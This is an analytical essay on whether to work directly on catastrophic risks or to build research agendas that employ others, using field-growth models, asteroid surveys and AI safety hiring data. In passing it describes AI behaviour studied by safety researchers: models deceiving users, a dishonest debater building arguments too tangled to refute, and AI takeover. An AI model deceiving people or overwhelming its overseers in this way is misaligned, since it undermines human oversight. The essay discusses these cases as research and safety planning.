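# Reducing a Catastrophic Risk Directly or Building Research Agendas That Employ Many Researchers

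## The choice and the quantities that decide it

People who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced AI, can work on the risk themselves or set up research on it for others to do. Both options use the same scarce time and money. Most of the literature on this trade-off is about AI, but the reasoning applies to any catastrophic risk.

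A researcher with two free years could join an existing project, such as a team that tests whether language models deceive their users, and run experiments there. Or she could spend the two years on a problem that hardly anyone studies yet, working out what the questions are, writing them up as an agenda, and finding a funder, in the hope that thirty people end up working on it. The agenda could lead to much more research than she could do alone, but it may attract nobody. Even if thirty people do come, some of them would have done useful safety work anyway, and somebody else might have written much the same agenda a year later.

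### The terms

The experiments would be direct work, meaning work whose own results lower the risk. Developing a vaccine is direct work on pandemics, but paying for a virologist's training is not, because it lowers the risk only through the virologist's later work.

A research agenda is a stated set of problems, with methods and reasons for them, that other researchers can take up. A general worry such as "AI systems might deceive us" is not yet an agenda, because it gives a newcomer nothing in particular to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a more usable example in May 2025. Its alignment team starts from a proposed safety method such as debate, in which AI systems train on a game that honest answers are supposed to win. The team writes out the full argument a developer would need to show that the method works, then looks for gaps, each of which becomes a problem for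 a specialist. For example, a dishonest AI debater can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially long to refute it. A complexity theorist can work on that problem without mastering the rest of the safety argument. Somebody has to do this sorting first. In an article on research strategy for existential risks, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson describe the problems in a young field as messy, entangled and vague, and say that progress stays slow until someone has identified the central questions and clarified the concepts.

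Marginal value is the value of one more unit of effort, given all the effort already being made. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value in some area, and the next person would produce 5. The average stays close to 10, but the 5 is what matters to someone deciding whether to join. The gap comes from diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra worker to add less than the one before. *The difference between true and tangible impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the standard example of medicine, where one more doctor does less good because there are already thousands. Diminishing returns reduce what the researcher would add to an established project, and they also mean that the thirtieth person on her agenda will probably add less than the third.

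The counterfactual is what would have happened if the person or funder had done something else. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR. The bystander saves the patient's life but damages their spine, and so does harm overall, because the paramedics would have achieved a full recovery. A fundraiser who brings in £1,000 is a closer parallel to the author of a research agenda. Total giving is a roughly constant share of GDP, so another charity would probably have received the money eventually, and the fundraiser has done good only if that charity would have achieved less with it. Similarly, researchers able to work on a hard new agenda would otherwise have done something else with their careers, so the benefit of employing them is only the difference between what they achieve on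 the agenda and what they would have achieved elsewhere.

Comparing the two options requires a common unit, and the researcher-year, meaning one year of one researcher's work, will serve. Thirty people working for two years make sixty researcher-years. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has modelled the cost-effectiveness of training programmes, uses a stricter unit called the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). The work must also happen now, and the researcher must stay in the profession. A year of work that departs from this standard counts for more or less than one. A programme's benefit is the expected number of quality-adjusted years with the programme minus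 the expected number without it.

The Center for AI Safety prefers this unit to estimating changes in the probability of catastrophe, which would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety. However, the unit excludes the labour of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. This matters little when choosing between two kinds of research, but it would undervalue an agenda whose main effect was a new law.

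### Places and people

Field-building is any activity meant to increase the number or skill of people working on a problem. It covers two different jobs. Creating an agenda defines problems that someone could usefully spend a year on, while recruiting finds and trains people to work on them.

BlueDot Impact recruits people into AI safety by running courses. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time roles in the field. If the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join, a staff of seven has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This estimate holds only if there are roles to fill. A trained recruit who cannot find a post does not reduce any risk, and neither does a research agenda that nobody joins.

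In technical AI safety, places currently look scarcer than people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the hiring evidence, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work. The 2026 fellows would therefore outnumber everyone who was in the field in 2025. By the same estimate, an agenda that employed thirty people, as in the example, would make up a twentieth of the technical field.

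Interviews support the same conclusion. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations could not absorb the juniors coming in, and its report suggests that training people who set agendas may be worth more to the field than supplying more people to existing ones. Most employers, though, wanted researchers who could carry out existing agendas quickly.

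This is limited support for writing agendas, because the report is a synthesis of impressions and the shortage it describes is mainly of senior researchers who can supervise. A new agenda eases that shortage only if it splits the work into pieces that people can do with little guidance, or that supervisors outside the field, such as university professors, can oversee. Some areas also have plenty of well-stated problems already. UK AISI thought in 2025 that the number of theorists working on alignment could grow tenfold on existing problems alone, and that most of those problems did not depend on progress on the others. If that was right, theoretical alignment research was short of people or money, and another list of problems would have added little.

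### The inequality

Writing the agenda is the better use of the two years if

s × N × g × T > k

The left side is the number of researcher-years the agenda can be expected to add, and the right side is the number it costs.

- s is the chance that the attempt produces a workable agenda, one that other researchers can take up and make progress on. If one attempt in five succeeds, s is 0.2.
- N is the number of researchers the agenda employs if it works, thirty in the example. The agenda's absorptive capacity, meaning the number it can employ before an extra one adds almost nothing, sets a ceiling on N. Lack of money or supervisors can keep N far below that ceiling.
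- g is what each of those researchers adds per year beyond their next best use, in units of one direct researcher-year. Someone who leaves an advertising firm may add a full unit. Someone who leaves an equally useful safety project adds nothing, because the displacement (the loss of what they would otherwise have done) cancels the gain. If the old project was the better one, g is negative.
- T is the expected number of extra years the agenda exists because of this effort. It is usually much shorter than the agenda's lifetime. An agenda may last twenty years, but if someone else would have produced its equivalent eighteen months later, T is 1.5. Years after the deadline, the uncertain date beyond which further work can no longer affect the risk, do not count.
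- k is the number of direct researcher-years given up. For two years of an ordinary project member's time it is 2, or less if the project would have hired somebody nearly as good in her place.

With thirty researchers and two years given up, the product of s, g and T has to exceed one fifteenth. If the attempt has an even chance of success, each researcher adds half a unit a year, and the agenda arrives four years early, the expected gain is 30 researcher-years against the 2 she gave up. If the chance is one in ten, each researcher adds a tenth of a unit a year, and the agenda arrives one year early, the expected gain is 0.3 researcher-years, and she should have joined the project. These figures are invented, but neither set is absurd, and the expected gains differ by a factor of a hundred. The following sections estimate each quantity, and a later calculation combines them.

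The terms multiply, so if one is near zero, the product is too, however large the others are. For example, publishing an agenda that could employ three hundred people adds no value if a rival group was about to publish the same one.

The terms also tend to be correlated, so it is risky to multiply their separate averages. Many researchers will want to work on a problem whose importance is obvious, but other people will also want to write its agenda, so a high N tends to come with a low T. Suppose two cases are equally likely: fifty researchers with half a year gained, or ten researchers with four years gained. Multiplying the averages (30 researchers and 2.25 years) gives 67.5 researcher-years, but the true expectation is 32.5.

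The inequality leaves out the few results that drafting an agenda usually produces and what a failed attempt may teach others to avoid, so its left side is somewhat too low. In the other direction, 80,000 Hours warns that a new project can accidentally prevent someone else from setting up a better version. The inequality also values a researcher-year next year the same as one today, whereas the Center for AI Safety discounts it by 20%, reasoning that early work does more to shape a growing field.

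### Where the question arises

Individuals face this choice when they plan their careers. 80,000 Hours argues in its review of field-building that a person who helps ten others into valuable roles is responsible for a fraction of what they achieve, and that these fractions may add up to more than the person would have achieved through direct work. It adds that this depends on what the ten would have done otherwise, which g is meant to account for. 80,000 Hours lists itself among the field-builders, so it has some stake in the conclusion, but it also grants that direct work can build a field, as when an academic trains dozens of students while doing research.

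Funders face the same choice with money instead of time, and k becomes the number of direct researcher-years the grant would otherwise have bought. The Alignment Project, a global fund for alignment research hosted by UK AISI, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000. Some of that money pays outside specialists to work on the kinds of problems set out in the institute's own agenda, so the same body pays for both stating problems and solving them.

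The more general version of the question belongs to macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale priorities matter most for the long-term future. EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering the field, largely at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's there, argued in a 2014 essay on the timing of existential risk work that most research on specific risks should be left until later. He made an exception for early research that gives a subject enough credibility to attract mainstream academics. Such research is both direct work and agenda creation, and its value may come mostly from the researchers it attracts.

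Macrostrategy has produced research agendas that others took up. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* traces the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration to Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who were looking for neglected issues of very large scale, and notes that the AI company Anthropic now works on it. Qureshi (2026), in *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity’s future*, estimates that the field probably has only dozens of dedicated researchers, so an agenda that employed thirty would be as large as a good part of the existing field. She infers that additional effort could go a long way, but a small headcount alone does not establish this. A field can also be small because its questions are hard to answer, and Qureshi concedes that macrostrategy researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality.

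## What one more direct worker achieves

Almost every estimate of what one more person would add to a field uses the field's headcount. The simplest estimate divides the total risk that the field removes by the number of its researchers. If 1,000 researchers together lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, each researcher's share is 0.002 percentage points.

That average is usually too high for a newcomer because of diminishing returns. It also ignores later research. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average would be the right measure if research that nobody did now could never be done, but that somebody will probably do it eventually. Estimating what one more worker adds therefore requires a curve that relates total work to total progress.

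### The logarithmic rule

The usual assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of total work. If a field has done Z researcher-years of work, the risk it has removed is

R(Z) = a × ln(Z / Z₀)

where Z₀ is the amount of work the field needs before it achieves anything, and a sets the scale. Every doubling then removes the same amount of risk, about 0.69a, whether the field goes from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. One more researcher-year adds the slope of the curve, which is a / Z. If n people all work for the same length of time, Z is proportional to n, and one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/n. Joining a field of 1,000 does a tenth as much as joining the same field when it had 100 people.

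The average under this rule is a × ln(Z / Z₀) / Z, which is ln(Z / Z₀) times the margin. For a field that has done a hundred times its starting amount of work, the average overstates the margin by a factor of 4.6.

Z has to be the total work the field will have done by the deadline, because later work counts too. Suppose a field has done 5,000 researcher-years and will do another 15,000 whatever our researcher decides. A year of her work raises the final total from 20,000 to 20,001, and her contribution is a / 20,000. Expected growth in a field therefore lowers the value of joining it today. AI safety has grown fast. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted 600 technical workers, double its estimate for 2022. Its author accepted, in reply to a comment, that the count had missed some organisations. If the true number were 900, one more worker's contribution would be a third lower than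 the published count implies.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, derived the logarithmic rule from uncertainty about how hard a problem is. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D and is solved once people have put D resources into it, with no benefit before then. People can estimate D fairly well for some tasks, such as giving every child a laptop, but for others, such as writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten. He roughly counts a problem as this uncertain if no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

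Someone that ignorant should spread their belief broadly and smoothly over the logarithm of D. Cotton-Barratt approximates this as a flat distribution between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then the share of the range already covered:

chance of success by z = ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

One more unit of work at z adds 1 / (z × ln(y / x)).

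For example, suppose the difficulty D could be anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each factor of ten. Each doubling of work then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The thousandth researcher-year adds about 0.011 points, and the ten-thousandth adds a tenth of that. If the field reaches 1,000 researcher-years without success, it can rule out all lower difficulties, so the next researcher-year adds slightly more, about 0.014 points. Cotton-Barratt gets much the same answer from a Pareto distribution, a standard way to represent ignorance of scale. Under that distribution, the next unit of work adds α / z, where z is the work done so far and α describes how quickly very high difficulties become less likely.

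This argument concerns expectations about a single problem, which will either be solved or not. Cotton-Barratt extends it to whole fields by assuming that difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are as beneficial to solve as easy ones, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take ten, and ten that take a hundred. If it starts with the easiest, it spends 10 researcher-years on the first batch, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, for roughly the same benefit each time.

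The result depends somewhat on the order of work. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field has 100 equally beneficial problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers work on all of them at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. The decline is gentler because researchers concentrate on fewer problems as they solve the others. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this matters much in practice, since research tends to raise more questions than it answers.

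The historical evidence is suggestive at best. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt grants that other causes may contribute. He also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress.

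Under both the logarithmic and square-root rules, the value of one more worker is proportional to 1 / n^η, where n is the number of workers in the field. The logarithmic rule has η = 1 and the square-root rule has η = 0.5. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, perhaps mostly for convenience, but used η = 0.375 for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. When a field doubles in size, the value of joining falls by half under the logarithmic rule, by 29% under the square-root rule, and by 23% at η = 0.375. Technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a newcomer became less useful on any of these curves, but perhaps by much less than half.

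None of them supplies the scale a, which has to come from a track record. In Cotton-Barratt's example from medicine, if investment in research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. Researchers trying to prevent something that has never happened have no comparable record, so their value for a is a guess.

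### Where the rule fails

The logarithmic rule is a starting point for people who know little about a problem, and they should drop it when they know more. When COVID-19 appeared, the rule would have greatly overvalued the first few million dollars spent on a vaccine, because nobody had spent anything on one yet. Raising the total from $1 million to $2 million could not have brought success appreciably closer, since neither sum would pay for distributing doses to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point that if part of a task predictably requires 1,000 units of resources, no smaller amount will complete the task, however lucky people are with the rest of the work.

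Indivisible projects cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If an experiment needs a team of 20 and has 12, the thirteenth person achieves nothing unless seven more join. She can still be worth adding if she does not know how many others will join. If she has a one in twenty chance of completing the team, her expected contribution is a twentieth of the whole project's value, which happens to equal the average per member. A funder who can pay for all eight missing people does not face this uncertainty and should value them as a group.

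Some work also has to happen in sequence. A trial with a two-year follow-up takes two years whether it has ten staff or a hundred. Extra people add little during the follow-up, so starting earlier helps more than hiring.

It is also hard to decide whose headcount to use. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the AI safety field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that technical and policy research lower risk only if governments and companies adopt the results. According to quick estimates in the review's summary, work on getting results adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites a count, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. If that ratio is roughly right, one more advocate may add much more than one more researcher, and a single n for the whole field hides the difference. However, Dickens did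 not seriously try to measure how much of each kind of work is being done, and he chose to focus on advocacy partly because it looked neglected.

### An estimate for an AI safety career

Estimates of the value of an AI safety career tend to follow the same steps, and the result depends heavily on the adjustment from the average worker's contribution to that of one additional worker.

Estimating what one direct worker achieves starts with the size of the risk. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation between two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt puts the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%. That figure presumably already accounts for safety research, so the risk without any research would be somewhat higher, but 35% is close enough here. Suppose the field has a 10% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise have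 happened. It then reduces the risk by 3.5 percentage points. If 1,000 people make their careers in the field, each reduces the risk by an average of 0.0035 percentage points, which is about one chance in 29,000 of preventing a takeover.

We can estimate what one more person adds by considering a field half the size. With 500 people, the chance of preventing takeover would surely be more than 5%, since they would work on the most promising problems. Suppose it would be 8%. Doubling the field to 1,000 people then added 2 of the 10 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, the next person adds 2 / (0.69 × 1,000), or about 0.0029 points, compared with an average of 0.01. Multiplying that by the 35% risk gives one chance in 100,000.

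The corrected figure is still very large by ordinary standards. If a takeover killed everyone alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it would save about 80,000 lives in expectation. This is why such estimates persuade people to enter the field even after large downward adjustments.

The weakest input is the 8%. If the guess were 9%, the result would be one in 200,000, and no existing data could show which figure is right. The curve may also not be smooth. Someone who thinks that only a large, well-organised team can make AI safe will expect little from the first few hundred people and much more from a later group. In that case, one more worker could achieve more than the average worker does.

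Researchers also differ enormously in output. If a few people produce most of a field's progress, the typical researcher achieves far less than the mean. A newcomer with no evidence about her own ability should still use the mean, because she might be one of those few, but she should revise the estimate as she gets evidence. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have filled her post.

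Finally, one more worker could do harm. Safety research may reassure decision-makers who ought to be worried, or publicise dangerous ideas. Dickens believes that past talk about AI's future importance encouraged people to build it. Dividing the field's total benefit by its headcount cannot give a negative result for any individual, so that calculation needs a separate allowance for harm.

### Asteroid surveys

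Planetary defence is a useful comparison because its direct results can be counted. Astronomers search for asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth's and work out whether any will hit. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to look for those larger than 1 kilometre, the threshold for a global catastrophe. About 200 were known then, some 20% of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives 874 found and an estimated 50 left. Finding all the rest would add only about 5% of the total. Under the logarithmic rule every doubling brings the same gain, so the rule must overstate the returns when a field is this close to finishing.

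Astronomers have found less than half of the asteroids larger than 140 metres, which could destroy a city. NASA lists 11,373 as found and about 14,000 as still to be found. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the share found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, or about 500 asteroids a year. The observation programme's 2025 budget was $41 million, roughly $80,000 per asteroid found, although some of the money goes to computing orbits and studying deflection.

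The next large investment is NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion infrared space telescope due for launch by June 2028. It is meant to raise the share of asteroids found to 90% within 12 years, or about 22,800 by 2040. If ground-based telescopes kept finding 500 a year until then, the total would reach about 18,800 without it. NEO Surveyor would thus add about 4,000 asteroids at $400,000 each, five times the earlier average. This calculation is crude. Ground-based discoveries may slow down as the remaining objects get harder to see, which would make the space telescope's contribution larger, or speed up when new observatories come into use. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of finding asteroids sooner. But it does show that the cost of each additional discovery can be far from the average, even where results are easy to measure.

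The telescope is also indivisible, since half of one would find nothing. When funding fell short, NASA postponed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and the estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, so spending less each year made the whole project more expensive. As of May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office with the help of one contractor. The NASA Office of Inspector General judged this staffing inadequate, and it expects the new telescopes to create much more follow-up work for observatories that already have maintenance problems. One more administrator or a replacement camera might well achieve more per dollar than average.

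Counting discoveries or papers can hide diminishing returns. According to the European Space Agency, the number of known near-Earth asteroids rose from 15,000 to 20,000 in the two and a half years to March 2019, and from 35,000 to 40,000 in the 19 months to November 2025. By that measure the field is becoming more productive, although hardly any of the largest asteroids remain to be found.

The value of further searching also depends partly on whether anyone develops a way to deflect the asteroids it finds. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that there is currently no way to deflect the city-destroying asteroids that remain untracked.

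### The common unit

Comparing direct work with agenda creation does not require most of these uncertain numbers. Suppose both options reduce the probability of the same catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth V. A researcher-year of either kind is worth its reduction in probability times V, so V cancels when one value is divided by the other, whether it represents 8 billion lives or all future generations. Under the logarithmic rule, a and Z also cancel, because both options add researcher-years to the same total. The inequality can therefore use researcher-years and omit the size of the risk.

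The cancellation is only approximate for a very large agenda. Thirty people working for four years add 120 researcher-years, which is small compared with a total of 20,000. An agenda that doubled the total would be worth about 31% less than a simple count would give, because its later researcher-years would each achieve less.

It fails altogether if the agenda aims at something other than the same risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can improve the long-term future without making an existential catastrophe less likely, for instance by influencing how power is distributed once AI matches human abilities, or what legal rights digital beings receive. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

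change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means doing nothing useful, and the subscript 1 means taking the action. The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from a better future if there is no catastrophe.

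In Forethought's example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. With K₀ set to 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the less valuable future subtracts 0.05. Forming the government is therefore a mistake, though someone who counted only the reduction in risk would recommend it.

Greenblatt makes a similar comparison for AI. If one project would cut the risk of AI takeover by 0.1% and another would make the future 5% better provided that no takeover happens, he thinks the second could very plausibly be better. Reading the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, the first project is worth 0.1% of the value of a future without takeover. With his 35% risk of takeover, the second is worth 0.65 × 5%, or 3.25%, which is about 32 times as much. Even if humans stay in control and the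 world is broadly democratic, he expects only 10 to 20% of the achievable value. Removing all takeover risk would multiply the expected value of the future by about 1.5, whereas going from 10% to 50% of the achievable value would multiply it by five.

However, these figures compare only the outcomes, not the researcher-years each would take. A 5% improvement in the whole future may be far harder to achieve than a 0.1% cut in risk. People also disagree about what would make the future better, and Greenblatt concedes that trying to improve it may be less cooperative than reducing a risk that nearly everyone wants to avoid.

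Bostrom has suggested a reason to ignore the right-hand term. He argues that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with little in between, because any sufficiently good civilisation would improve until it was close to the best possible. Forethought finds this implausible because, for example, a permanent dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. It also argues that decisions made this century about values and institutions could become permanent. Without that permanence, a 5% improvement might fade long before it added up to much.

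For an agenda of this kind, g in the inequality requires a conversion rate. If the risk of takeover is 35%, a direct researcher-year that lowers it by one in a million is worth as much as a researcher-year that makes the surviving future about 1.5 parts in a million better, provided the improvement lasts.

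## How an agenda comes to employ many people

A research agenda starts with one person or a small team. Others join when they find a task in it that they can do and someone who will pay them to do it. An important idea may create very few such jobs, in which case N in the inequality is small.

### From an idea to a job

Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose influence over society little by little as AI systems replace them, without any single moment of takeover. A few months after a paper set out the idea, one of its authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of concrete projects for other people. A historian could start right away on one of them, a study of how and why power shifted in Japan's Meiji Restoration or under the East India Company's rule in India.

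Without a clear problem statement, people who want to help do not know where to begin. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) reports that the company's alignment team often met AI researchers who cared about catastrophic risk but could not tell what present-day research would be useful to developers later. UK AISI warns that researchers who cannot tell which problems are critical tend to choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. Readers can also misunderstand the problem. Some took the paper on gradual disempowerment to be mainly about competition, and one of its co-authors fears they will think that dealing with competition is a full solution.

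The problem also has to divide into parts that people can work on separately. UK AISI's safety argument for debate is incomplete if some unusual situation could still make the trained model misbehave, so the institute treats finding such situations as a separate problem. Specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can work on it without understanding a whole network, while debate researchers assume that somebody will solve it. If a problem does not divide, every newcomer has to learn the whole argument first, and some have to wait for other people's results.

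Newcomers then need a way to tell whether their work has succeeded. In one test that UK AISI proposes, a team deliberately trains bad goals into a model, and other researchers apply a safety method without knowing how the team did it. The test measures how much of the bad behaviour remains. A student can run it without asking anyone whether the method worked. Where no such test exists, an experienced researcher has to judge each piece of work, which takes up the time of the scarcest people in the field. Gradual disempowerment has no agreed measure yet. Finding one is the project on the list that the author most wants to do, but the author is making no effort to do it.

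Shared tools, data and computing power let newcomers start the research itself sooner. Without them, each group has to build its own, and some researchers stay away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models.

Funding turns a spare-time project into a job. *Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that a good undergraduate could make useful progress on many of its projects in 10 to 20 hours, and it offered comments on the first ten one-page plans. Seven had arrived by the list's last update, but a one-page plan takes far less work than a year of research. Funding may also be harder to get for a new agenda than for an old one. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for MATS. Funders of independent researchers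 said they preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

Researchers also need publications and future jobs, or they will probably leave when the grant ends. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote a list of open problems with three colleagues in 2021. They aimed it at academics and left out a full discussion of existential risk because much of that audience would not have been receptive. In 2022, he published a version that does discuss it.

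Career incentives can make a field grow whether or not its results are useful. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. According to Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in the publication Transformer, it attracted academics who study language processing partly because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to give grants to. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest misguided.

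### Four agendas compared

Hendrycks's 2022 list, Anthropic's recommendations, the gradual disempowerment projects and UK AISI's agenda meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| | Hendrycks | Anthropic | *Gradual Disempowerment* | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Research areas suited to machine learning experiments, with project ideas in the 2021 paper | Open problems, some with a proposed experimental set-up | Questions and case studies, many small enough for an undergraduate to start | Gaps in a safety argument, matched to academic disciplines |
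| Signs of success | A description of what advanced work would look like | Experimental tests for some problems, while others remain vague | Mostly still to be worked out | Proofs and experiments, though many problems are not yet concrete enough |
| Help for newcomers | Outside the list's standard headings | None | Comments on ten short plans | An expert to consult and computing credits |
| Money | Outside the list's standard headings | None | None | £50,000 to £1 million per project |

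Hendrycks describes every area under the same eight headings, including what researchers are doing now and what critics say. He also rates each area for importance, neglectedness and tractability. His entry for current work on automated moral philosophy research was "Nothing". He therefore rated the area highly neglected, but a newcomer also had nobody to learn from.

Only UK AISI offered money, and it got by far the largest response. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. Staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Successful applicants could also get computing credits and an alignment researcher to discuss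 ideas with, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £27 million pays for at most 270 researcher-years.

Some of those researcher-years do not belong to UK AISI's own agenda. UK AISI accepted proposals on problems outside its list and gave one grant to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. UK AISI had already described Scientist AI as an existing agenda in May 2025, so the grant expanded another group's agenda. Other grantees look more like new recruits, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. It is unclear how many of the 60 projects fall into each group.

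Whoever writes an agenda does not have to provide every condition. Anthropic offered no support for work on its list, but it helps fund the Alignment Project, and UK AISI told applicants to look at Anthropic's list for ideas. A researcher could therefore have taken a problem from Anthropic's list and asked UK AISI to fund the work.

The budget seems to have limited the number of grants more than a shortage of problems did. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open. UK AISI expected applications that summer, but later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Many of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications may have been weak, but 41 had passed a first assessment of relevance and feasibility. Funding those 41 at the average grant of about £450,000 would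 have cost roughly £18 million.

### The mentor limit

In their 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues distinguished three types of researcher. Connectors link theory to experiments and develop new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing line. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but their main strength is managing people and projects.

Most small organisations had grown around one Connector's idea, so they wanted Iterators to test it and had little use for a second Connector. When asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people's ideas were not very good. Organisations began to need Amplifiers when they approached 20 staff, so an agenda that employs thirty people would need managers as well as a founder and experimenters. Demand for Connectors was changing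 by late 2025, and most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

Connectors take the longest to train. An Iterator with proven technical ability can become useful fairly soon, once they have a problem to work on and a community. yams and colleagues found that Connectors mature by arguing with a range of experts, who have little time. This long training slows growth, because an agenda can expand only as fast as it gains people who can supervise others.

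Suppose each mentor takes on k people a year, a fraction p of them become mentors, and a fraction q of existing mentors leave each year. If trainees can become mentors after one year, then

yearly growth in mentors = k × p − q

If each mentor takes on two trainees a year, one in ten trainees becomes a mentor, and 5% of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors grows by 15% a year and doubles in about five years. If trainees need four years to become mentors, growth falls to about 10% a year and doubling takes just over seven years. Technical AI safety as a whole doubled in size in three years, so either mentors took on more than two trainees a year each or many recruits already had enough research experience to need little training.

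A new agenda usually has only one mentor at the start, its founder. Suppose each mentor takes on three people at the start of every year, and one in three of them can mentor others after two years. The agenda has 3 recruits in the first year, 6 in the second, 12 in the third, 21 in the fourth and 36 in the fifth. It does not reach thirty people until its fifth year, even with generous assumptions and no shortage of money or applicants.

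Whether slow growth reduces the value of starting early depends on the deadline. If the deadline is distant, an agenda that starts four years earlier also reaches its full size four years earlier, so the gain is still 30 × 4 = 120 researcher-years. But if the deadline comes four years after the earlier start, the gain is only the 3 + 6 + 12 + 21 = 42 researcher-years of work that the recruits do before then.

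MATS, which places applicants with mentors, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* Of these, 804 reached the final stage and 126 (5.7%) led to offers. Research groups ranked 189 applicants as candidates for a place, and the 63 who did not receive offers went onto a waiting list. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

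The number of places has grown much more slowly, but a shortage of mentors does not fully explain this. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so mentors increased by 75% and fellows by only 22%. Some of the new mentors may supervise projects jointly, and others may have time for only one fellow. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part. The programme may be limited more by a lack of money, or of mentors who meet its standards, than by a lack of volunteers.

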